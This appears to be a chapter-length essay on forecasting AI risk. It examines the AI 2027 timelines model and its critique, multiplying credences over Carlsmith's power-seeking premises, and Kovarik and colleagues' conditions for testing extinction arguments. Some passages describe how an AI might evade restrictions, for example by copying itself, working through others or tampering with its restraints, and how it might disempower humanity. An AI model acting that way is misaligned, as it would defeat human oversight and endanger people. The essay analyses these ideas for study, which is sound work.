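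Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. From 2024 it doubled about every three and a half months, though that figure is based on only a few systems. If the doubling time is constant, the horizon grows exponentially and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls such a line a great place for a forecast to start.

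Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. These are their main inputs, with the middle value where they gave a range:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's result for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |
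| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement, between measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% | Judgement |
| Cut in each doubling time, if so | 10% | 10% | None given |
| Speed-up of software research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times | Judgement |

Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough, but raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work in several ways. The simulation picks a random value from a range for most inputs, calculates when the superhuman coder arrives, and repeats this many times. Both forecasters' median date was in 2027. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

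They preferred a second method, which estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as handling very large programs or working without feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch got 2032 with their own inputs. After allowing for factors outside both methods, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The published summary included all these dates, so a careful reader could see that the story's timeline was faster than its authors' median estimates.

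### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pen name went through the code. The result was titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which concentrates on the runs in which doublings get faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all of them is:

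4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The infinitely many doubling times add up to only ten times the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. After that date the formula gives nonsense. When titotal used it for 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

The sum does not include the starting horizon. If *n* doublings remain, they take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table applies this formula to several cases, counting a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000, as Lifland and Jurkovic do. The table leaves out any help that AI gives to research.

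| From | To | Doublings | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.7 | 206 months | just under 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years to the forecast on the constant trend, but only eight months on the accelerating one. Two people who both assume the accelerating trend could therefore disagree widely about how good an AI must be to replace programmers and still forecast almost the same date.

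The last row is based on a test by a Reddit user whom titotal credits. The user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. But the median moved to 2035, because many runs used other curves.

This does not invalidate the curve, because the simulation stops once the horizon is long enough and never uses an infinite one. Many good formulas also fail outside their proper range. But the date depends heavily on the 10% cut per doubling, which Lifland and Jurkovic did not justify and originally held fixed in every run. The horizon would become infinite at 90 months with a 5% cut and at 30 months with a 15% cut.

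Lifland answers the nanosecond test in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the project published in December 2025. He argues that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. That is a reasonable way to use the model, but it means the model cannot correct a poor choice of doubling time, because the measured horizon does little to constrain the result once someone has chosen the other two numbers.

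### What the text and graphs had not made plain

The 10% was in a table in the published text, and anyone could have done the sum. Other assumptions were harder to see.

One assumption was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The simulation multiplies the speed of software research by about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's version, by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. According to the text, the rate of progress rises exponentially between the two, so the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, at the halfway point. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made software progress 3% to 30% faster.

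The critique attributed this to a badly chosen equation, but the forecasters investigated and found a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. Correcting the bug moved his median later by nine months. Lifland concedes that the original text was not precise enough to prove what he had intended. Readers therefore could not have learned from the text which formula the simulation used, or from the code that Lifland had intended a different one.

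The same multiplier applied to every run, so even in the runs labelled "exponential", the horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. A reader who saw that Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to faster growth could easily think that about half the runs continued the trend.

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic published a graph of an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. Instead of this curve, the code contains ranges of dates that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal wrote that the text had left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters say that the curve informed their choices, and they have added a sentence saying so. The curve also depended on their guess that scores would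 level off at around 2.0, compared with their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. Nobody in the dispute believed that result, but it shows how little the date could be determined from the scores alone.

The graph that most people saw did not come from the simulation. It showed past systems' horizons with a curve rising steeply into 2027, and the caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, not 10%. Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the story's authors, later cited new AI systems that fell on the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. After the critique, the authors discovered that another bug had made the curve differ from its caption. They apologised, and noted that the simulation's own central run rose more slowly in 2025. If they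 had plotted that run, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines, so in that respect the error had weakened their case.

The critique took eleven weeks to appear, although the code was public and only about 300 lines long. Few people who read a forecast will read its code, and those who do may not find every problem. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had looked at the simulation earlier and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who missed many of the problems that titotal found. The forecasters' account of the interpolation bug came eight months after the original publication.

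### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland had already begun revising the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision took better account of diminishing returns to research, treated the 10% as uncertain, and let the acceleration begin later in some runs. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. The changes the two had prompted, plus a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

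The authors also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They had suggested that companies were releasing new systems sooner after training them, so the true trend was steeper than it looked. But titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it was.

They still think that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and Lifland now says he should have given this more than a 45% chance. His main argument is that, under METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so such an AI can exist only if growth at some point becomes faster than exponential. He adds that very long tasks mostly call for planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one task to another, so extending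 the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 may be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

Both arguments are about what happens eventually, so neither implies that the acceleration had begun when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. If doublings took a steady 4.5 months until the horizon reached one working week, and only then started to shrink by 10% each, the first stage would take about 33 months and the infinite horizon would come after 78 months instead of 45. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating the difficulty of different doublings before he knew what the estimates implied. He found that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple.

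The two sides disagree less about the quality of the evidence than the critique's title suggests. METR's graph had eleven data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, each with a story about why some points mattered more than others. The curves reached Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2026, mid-2027, mid-2029, 2031 or never, and titotal endorsed none of them. The forecasters replied that the passage would have fitted in on their own blog, and they have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

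Lifland and titotal disagree about what to do with such a model. In titotal's view, it is too weak to base life decisions on, and people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people have to assume something about timing. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to act as if transformative AI is near or far away. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

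### Where the forecast stands in 2026

At the end of 2025, the project replaced both methods with a single new model, which does not use RE-Bench. It kept the accelerating curve, but the cut in time from one doubling to the next has a middle value of 8% instead of 10%. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, that change alone would delay the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

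The new model predicts a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. According to the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's timelines had become slightly shorter again and its forecasters were somewhat more confident. The forecasts still depend heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project compared Kokotajlo's forecast with a colleague's and described the biggest difference outside the model's explicit inputs as one of "vibes".

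The authors did an early check of their original doubling time using GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the rise from 15 minutes implies a doubling time of about 7 months. Measured from 1 April, when the simulation started, it implies about 4 months according to the authors' reply, slightly faster than they had assumed. But they counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August, and there are about 4.2. Correcting this gives a little over 5 months, slightly slower than they had assumed. With either figure, a single system is not enough to show whether their assumption was right.

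### A weak model and a wrong forecast

The critique gives good reasons to think that the original model was poorly supported, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If the simulation would have produced a date in the late 2020s almost regardless of what METR had measured, its output has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a reader should return to the credence they had before seeing it. That credence may be high for someone who already expected superhuman coders by 2028. The repaired model still gave about a 30% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and the project's forecasts have moved earlier since the start of 2026.

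Events will not quickly settle how good the model is either. The chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 is 55% on the original model and 30% on the repaired one. If one arrives by then, that outcome will have been about 1.8 times as probable on the original model. If none does, that outcome will have been about 1.6 times as probable on the repaired one. Either result would be weaker evidence about the original code than arithmetic anyone could have done in April 2025.

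## How doubt adds up over many premises

Several other things would have to happen for a superhuman coder to lead to catastrophe. A person can be fairly confident that each will happen and still have good reason to doubt that all of them will.

### Multiplying conditional credences

The probability that four claims are all true is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B/A) × P(C/A and B) × P(D/A and B and C)

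This is the product rule. Rearranging the formula for conditional probability gives the rule for two claims, P(S and T) = P(T) × P(S/T). Repeating the step extends it to any number of claims.

*The Basic Case For Doom* has four premises: humans build a superintelligence, it is an agent, it is misaligned, and it causes a catastrophe. If each premise has a probability of 1/2 given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 1/16, or 6.25%. Out of sixteen equally likely futures, humans build a superintelligence in eight, it is an agent in four of those eight, it is misaligned in two of those four, and it causes a catastrophe in one of those two. Bentham's Bulldog's own figures of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 multiply to 6.3%.

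The steps do not have to be independent, because each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones hold. But using the 0.21 from the earlier example for the last factor, instead of the conditional 0.7, would count the doubt about misalignment twice and lower the total from 6.3% to 1.9%.

### Adams's bound

People often say how sure they are of each premise without assuming the others. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much can then be said about the conclusion. He defined a claim's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability, and proved that in a valid argument:

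uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

If the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false.

Suppose an argument has six premises and a reader is 90% sure of each. The uncertainties add up to 60%, so the reader should be at least 40% sure of the conclusion. The chance that all six premises are true can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures, with each premise false in ten of them. If no two premises are ever false together, at least one is false in sixty futures, and all six are true in only forty. If all six are false in the same ten futures, they are all true in the other ninety. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁶,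 or about 53%.

Small doubts about many premises can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, someone can be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose. Together, those thousand premises imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

Adams's bound is most useful to people who are nearly certain of their premises. With six premises, a reader would have to be more than 99% sure of each for the bound to guarantee a 95% credence in the conclusion. With four premises at 50% each, the uncertainties total 200%, and the bound guarantees nothing. Conditional credences are harder to think about, but they give the exact chance that all the premises are true.

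### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigns a probability to each premise of an argument, conditional on the earlier premises being true. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he worked. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

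The table gives his premises in shortened form. Each credence assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
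| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks it is very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. On premise 5, he compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

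He asks readers not to take the numbers too seriously. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Swings this large are normal when six uncertain numbers are multiplied. If each of his credences were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be nearly 13%, about eight times as much. Yet few people can tell by introspection whether they are 40% or 50% sure of something.

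In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He left the old figures for the premises in place, so readers can't tell from the report which ones had changed.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own credences. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told them that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a loose sense of how likely they found each one. Here are six of the dozen, including four people whose views on other parts of the argument have already come up:

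| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
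| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares's estimate was higher still, at more than 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's. Most of that gap comes from Thorstad's answers on premises 3 and 5. If Thorstad had given Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other figures, his overall estimate would have been about 0.7%.

Wallace, a philosopher, and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but they agree about very little, which can't be seen from the totals alone. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thinks people almost certainly will, but expects early failures to teach them how to prevent serious ones. If such systems became possible tomorrow and nothing else changed, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would hardly change.

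Some of the spread may come from the wording. An academic computer scientist who reviewed the report gave premise 6 a credence far below 0.1%, possibly because they had understood it differently from everyone else. (How much weight to give to other people's estimates, including those of organised groups of forecasters, is a separate question.)

### Why the product is a lower bound

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The two numbers can be consistent, because a disaster could also happen in a way the premises don't describe.

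The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the general point about an argument of his own, which has five premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is valid, but its conclusion could be true even if a premise were false:

P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(conclusion true but some premise false)

The second term can't be negative, so a reader's credence in the conclusion can't consistently be lower than the chance that all the premises are true. A critic who lowers the first term from 5% to 1% has shown that this argument supports only 1%, but hasn't addressed the second term, so the conclusion may still be more likely than that.

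Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound, even for disasters before 2070 in which AI seeks power. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. His figure also leaves out other kinds of disaster, such as people using AI to seize power.

A reader who is too confident in the premises will get a lower bound on the conclusion's probability that is too high. If the argument has an unstated premise, the bound doesn't apply until someone adds that premise and gives it a credence.

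The wording of Dung's premises also makes it easy to multiply the wrong probabilities, because four of the five begin with "if". One is that if humanity can build AI capable of disempowering it by 2100, then such AI will exist by 2100. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that humanity can build it, and a 50% chance that it will exist if humanity can. In textbook logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The chance of that here is 5%, so the statement has a 95% chance of being true. Multiplying 10% by 95% gives 9.5%, which overstates the chance that such AI will exist. The correct calculation multiplies 10% by the conditional credence of 50%, which gives 5%.

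### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later called this way of reaching a low probability the "multiple-stage fallacy".

One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and the product rule is valid. But Silver needed Trump's chance of surviving each stage given that he had survived all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

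A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being a brilliant campaigner, who would pass each of six stages with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance of being an ordinary one, who would pass each with a probability of 40%. His chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is 50%. But each success is evidence that he is brilliant, so his chances of passing each stage, given that he passed the earlier ones, are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. These multiply to 11%, seven times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% for every stage.

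In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspects that something similar happened to Carlsmith. Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares thinks the credence in each later step should often be close to 1, because if the first few steps of a story come true, whoever told it was probably right about something important.

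He then tested himself. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps in a three-step version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. For a six-step version, he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His beliefs had not changed, so he took the gap as a sign that he was not immune to the fallacy.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. His report includes the three-step version, and he gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

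His main answer is that using fewer premises can hide how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true. Someone could reduce the argument to "AI arrives by 2070" and "everyone dies as a result". The second step would contain all the questions about alignment, deployment and whether people could correct their mistakes, and it would be easy to give it a high probability without thinking about any of them. A prediction that fits into one sentence can still be very unlikely. His example, in his reply to Soares, is that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery.

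Carlsmith agrees that when several steps share a cause, a good argument should state it, perhaps as a premise. Rapid AI progress and incompetent institutions are two possible shared causes. He is less sure that the steps share enough to raise his overall estimate of the risk much, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. But he told Soares that he was considering changing his figure for premise 5, because humanity may be much more likely than he had assumed to lose control altogether if there is a trillion dollars of damage.

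Soares suggests that the gap between 5% and 77% comes mostly from disagreements about the world rather than from the method. For example, he expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he doubts that humanity will get a useful warning.

Soares also objects to how the calculation treats survival. In Carlsmith's version, humanity survives if any one of six things fails to happen, which makes survival look easy. Soares proposes an alternative in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. With illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%.

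Carlsmith fairly replies that this depends on whether survival really needs all three. Suppose humanity has a 22.5% chance of having all three advantages, a 90% chance of surviving if it does, and a 40% chance otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 0.225 × 0.9 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 51%. Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions gives a lower bound on the probability of an outcome if the conditions are jointly enough for it, and an upper bound if the outcome requires them all. Someone can therefore make disaster, or survival, look unlikely by listing many "requirements" that are not strictly required.

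### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban such AI. In alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI with harmful goals.

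Disaster happens only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, one after another, where the first head saves everyone. They calculate the chance of disaster from the estimates of several imaginary people. In the table, each figure above the last row is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
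|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist arrives at the same 1/16 as a reader who gives even chances to the four steps of *The Basic Case For Doom*, because both multiply four conditional chances. But scepticism affects the two estimates in opposite ways. A sceptic who reads a story of destruction calls each step speculative and gives it a low number, so the risk looks small. The risk may look large to someone with the same temperament who reads a list of survival stories and calls those speculative.

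Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden on optimists to say how humanity will survive. They have a point, but an optimist doesn't have to defend any single story. The moderate optimist gives no story more than a 50% chance and still puts humanity's chance of survival at almost 94%. Getting the risk very low takes more confidence. To keep it to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail.

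Two slips in the paper show how easily such calculations go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues say that the strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

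Correlation matters here too, and this time it makes disaster more likely. If AI systems and people are in conflict over resources, that undermines alignment and also makes oversight harder. Oversight should therefore be less likely to succeed when alignment has failed, and an estimate that treats the two as independent will understate the risk.

The risk also depends on the period considered. Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over thousands of years, whereas Carlsmith's report stops at 2070. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues expect small risks to build up in this way, though the yearly risk could fall if better AI also improves oversight.

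An argument can also exaggerate a danger by listing many separate ways for it to happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, because anything lower feels dismissive. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total is 18%.

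### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

All these totals assume that the reasoning behind them is good. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is watertight. The argument may have a flaw in its theory, in its model of the problem or in its calculations. To allow for this, a reader can use the formula:

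P(disaster) = P(disaster/argument holds) × P(argument holds) + P(disaster/argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of disaster. A reader is 60% sure that the argument holds, and would put the chance at 2% if it were flawed. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.308, or about 31%.

Arguments about AI can have all three kinds of flaw. If Belrose and Pope are right that AI systems do not have goals in the way the argument assumes, the argument's theory is wrong. If Carlsmith's premises leave out a common cause, the model is wrong. The interpolation bug in the timelines simulation was a calculation error that stayed in public code for months.

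The 2% in the example is the reader's fallback, and it can matter as much as the argument. With a fallback of 20%, the corrected estimate would be 38%. The fallback should not be zero, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. It also doesn't have to be 50%, since people can have good reasons to think something is unlikely before anyone argues for it.

Before lowering an estimate because of general doubts, readers should also check whether it already allows for them. Carlsmith reports two such doubts about his own argument. It feels to him like a very specific story about the future, and such stories are usually wrong. Also, the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already. He says he tried, hazily, to allow for both doubts in his credences, so anyone who discounts his 5% again for the same reasons is counting them twice.

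Arguments for safety, which were the main concern of Ord and his co-authors, need the same correction. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because physicists had calculated that its chance of causing a disaster was tiny. If the calculated odds of disaster are one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, we learn very little about the real risk from that figure, because nearly all of the risk is in the cases where the argument is wrong.

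The strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories*, whose estimate is 0.01%, has a similar problem. With the same 60% trust and 2% fallback, the corrected figure is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.8%, which is about eighty times the original estimate. The same correction cut the earlier 50% estimate by less than half. To keep the corrected figure at or below 0.02% with that fallback, the optimist would have to be at least 99.5% sure that nothing was seriously wrong with the argument.

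## Premises about systems that do not yet exist

Readers can rarely become 99.5% sure of an argument by rereading it. Engineers who need that much confidence in a bridge load it with weights, and drug companies run trials. The four steps of *The Basic Case For Doom* are about a system nobody has built, so anyone testing them has to use weaker systems, simplified models and forecasts.

### The experiment nobody should run

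The direct test would be to build a misaligned superintelligence and see what happens. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that people should not run this experiment unless they are already confident that it won't cause extinction. Less direct experiments have a milder form of the same problem, because they usually require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. Humanity's survival so far doesn't help test the argument either, because almost nobody on either side expected AI to have killed everyone by now.

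That leaves theory, where someone could describe a simplified world exactly and prove what a very powerful AI would do in it. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a world would have to contain to test an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their version, virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, and even if it is, pursuing a goal that far may be impossible in practice.

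They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will move and the rocket is too slow to arrive first. Alice and Bob agree to settle the matter with a model. It doesn't have to be accurate in every respect, but it must include the direction of the rocket, a Moon that moves, and the time the journey takes. If the Moon in the model is stationary, the rocket will always hit it, so a hit is no evidence against Bob. A model with all three features can still be inadequate, for example if it leaves out the Moon's diameter.

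Their argument about AI has four parts. People will specify their values imperfectly, an imperfect goal will give the AI reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, enough of this will kill everyone, and restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues derive five conditions for a model that could test this argument:

- People, happiness and harm must be made of smaller parts. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying harm.
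- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat crash in a racing game is not enough.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions. It could work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with whatever restrains it, or use some effect that its designers did not know about.
- The people who choose the model must at least have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

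To illustrate the fourth condition, they imagine a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, or rub out the chalk. A model that treats staying inside the circle as a law of nature cannot represent any of these actions.

A proof also requires that experts can find a strategy for each goal and show that it is close to the best possible. They can do this for some kinds of poker and for simple Markov decision processes, such as the fork in the road used earlier to explain Turner and colleagues' theorems. But that fork contains no people, and nothing in it can be taken apart. Nobody can do this for the real world, which meets the other conditions. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect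 the risk of extinction from AI, even if it is real.

They have not proved that an informative model must be too hard to solve, and a model that is too hard for proofs can still be useful for experiments. They also allow that the question may split into sub-problems that simpler models can handle. For example, Alice and Bob could measure the rocket's speed one day and the Moon's orbit the next. This is harder with AI because the parts may interact, since how well a restriction holds could depend on what the AI is trying to do.

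The four steps are one rough way to split the question, and people can observe more about some than about others:

| Step | Now | Later | Perhaps too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | How fast AI is improving, and at what | Whether AI can do AI research without people | Whether a system can far surpass people at nearly everything |
| Agency | Whether systems pursue an aim for days | Whether they do so for months or years | Whether a superintelligence has lasting goals |
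| Misalignment | Whether training produces the intended behaviour in today's systems | Whether the same methods work on systems that are harder to supervise | What a system does when nobody can stop it |
| Catastrophe | How quickly people notice and stop misbehaving systems | Whether defences keep up | Whether a superintelligence could defeat every defence |

### Measuring progress towards superintelligence

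For step one, the obvious evidence is METR's time horizons, the trend that the *AI 2027* forecasters extended. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2.

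This works well if some tasks are much too hard for the system. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer.

Suppose for simplicity that all 31 tasks take exactly eight hours and a system completes 80% of them. Its horizon is 32 hours if *b* is 1 and 128 hours if *b* is 0.5. The value of *b* has to come from tasks of eight hours or less, although the horizon is much longer. The small number of tasks also matters, because with *b* fixed at 1, about three more successes would raise the success rate to 90% and the horizon from 32 hours to 72.

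The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this might reduce the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range of the best systems' horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter agreed that the current measurements are noisy, but replied that six years of earlier data and similar trends elsewhere also support the conclusion that progress is exponential.

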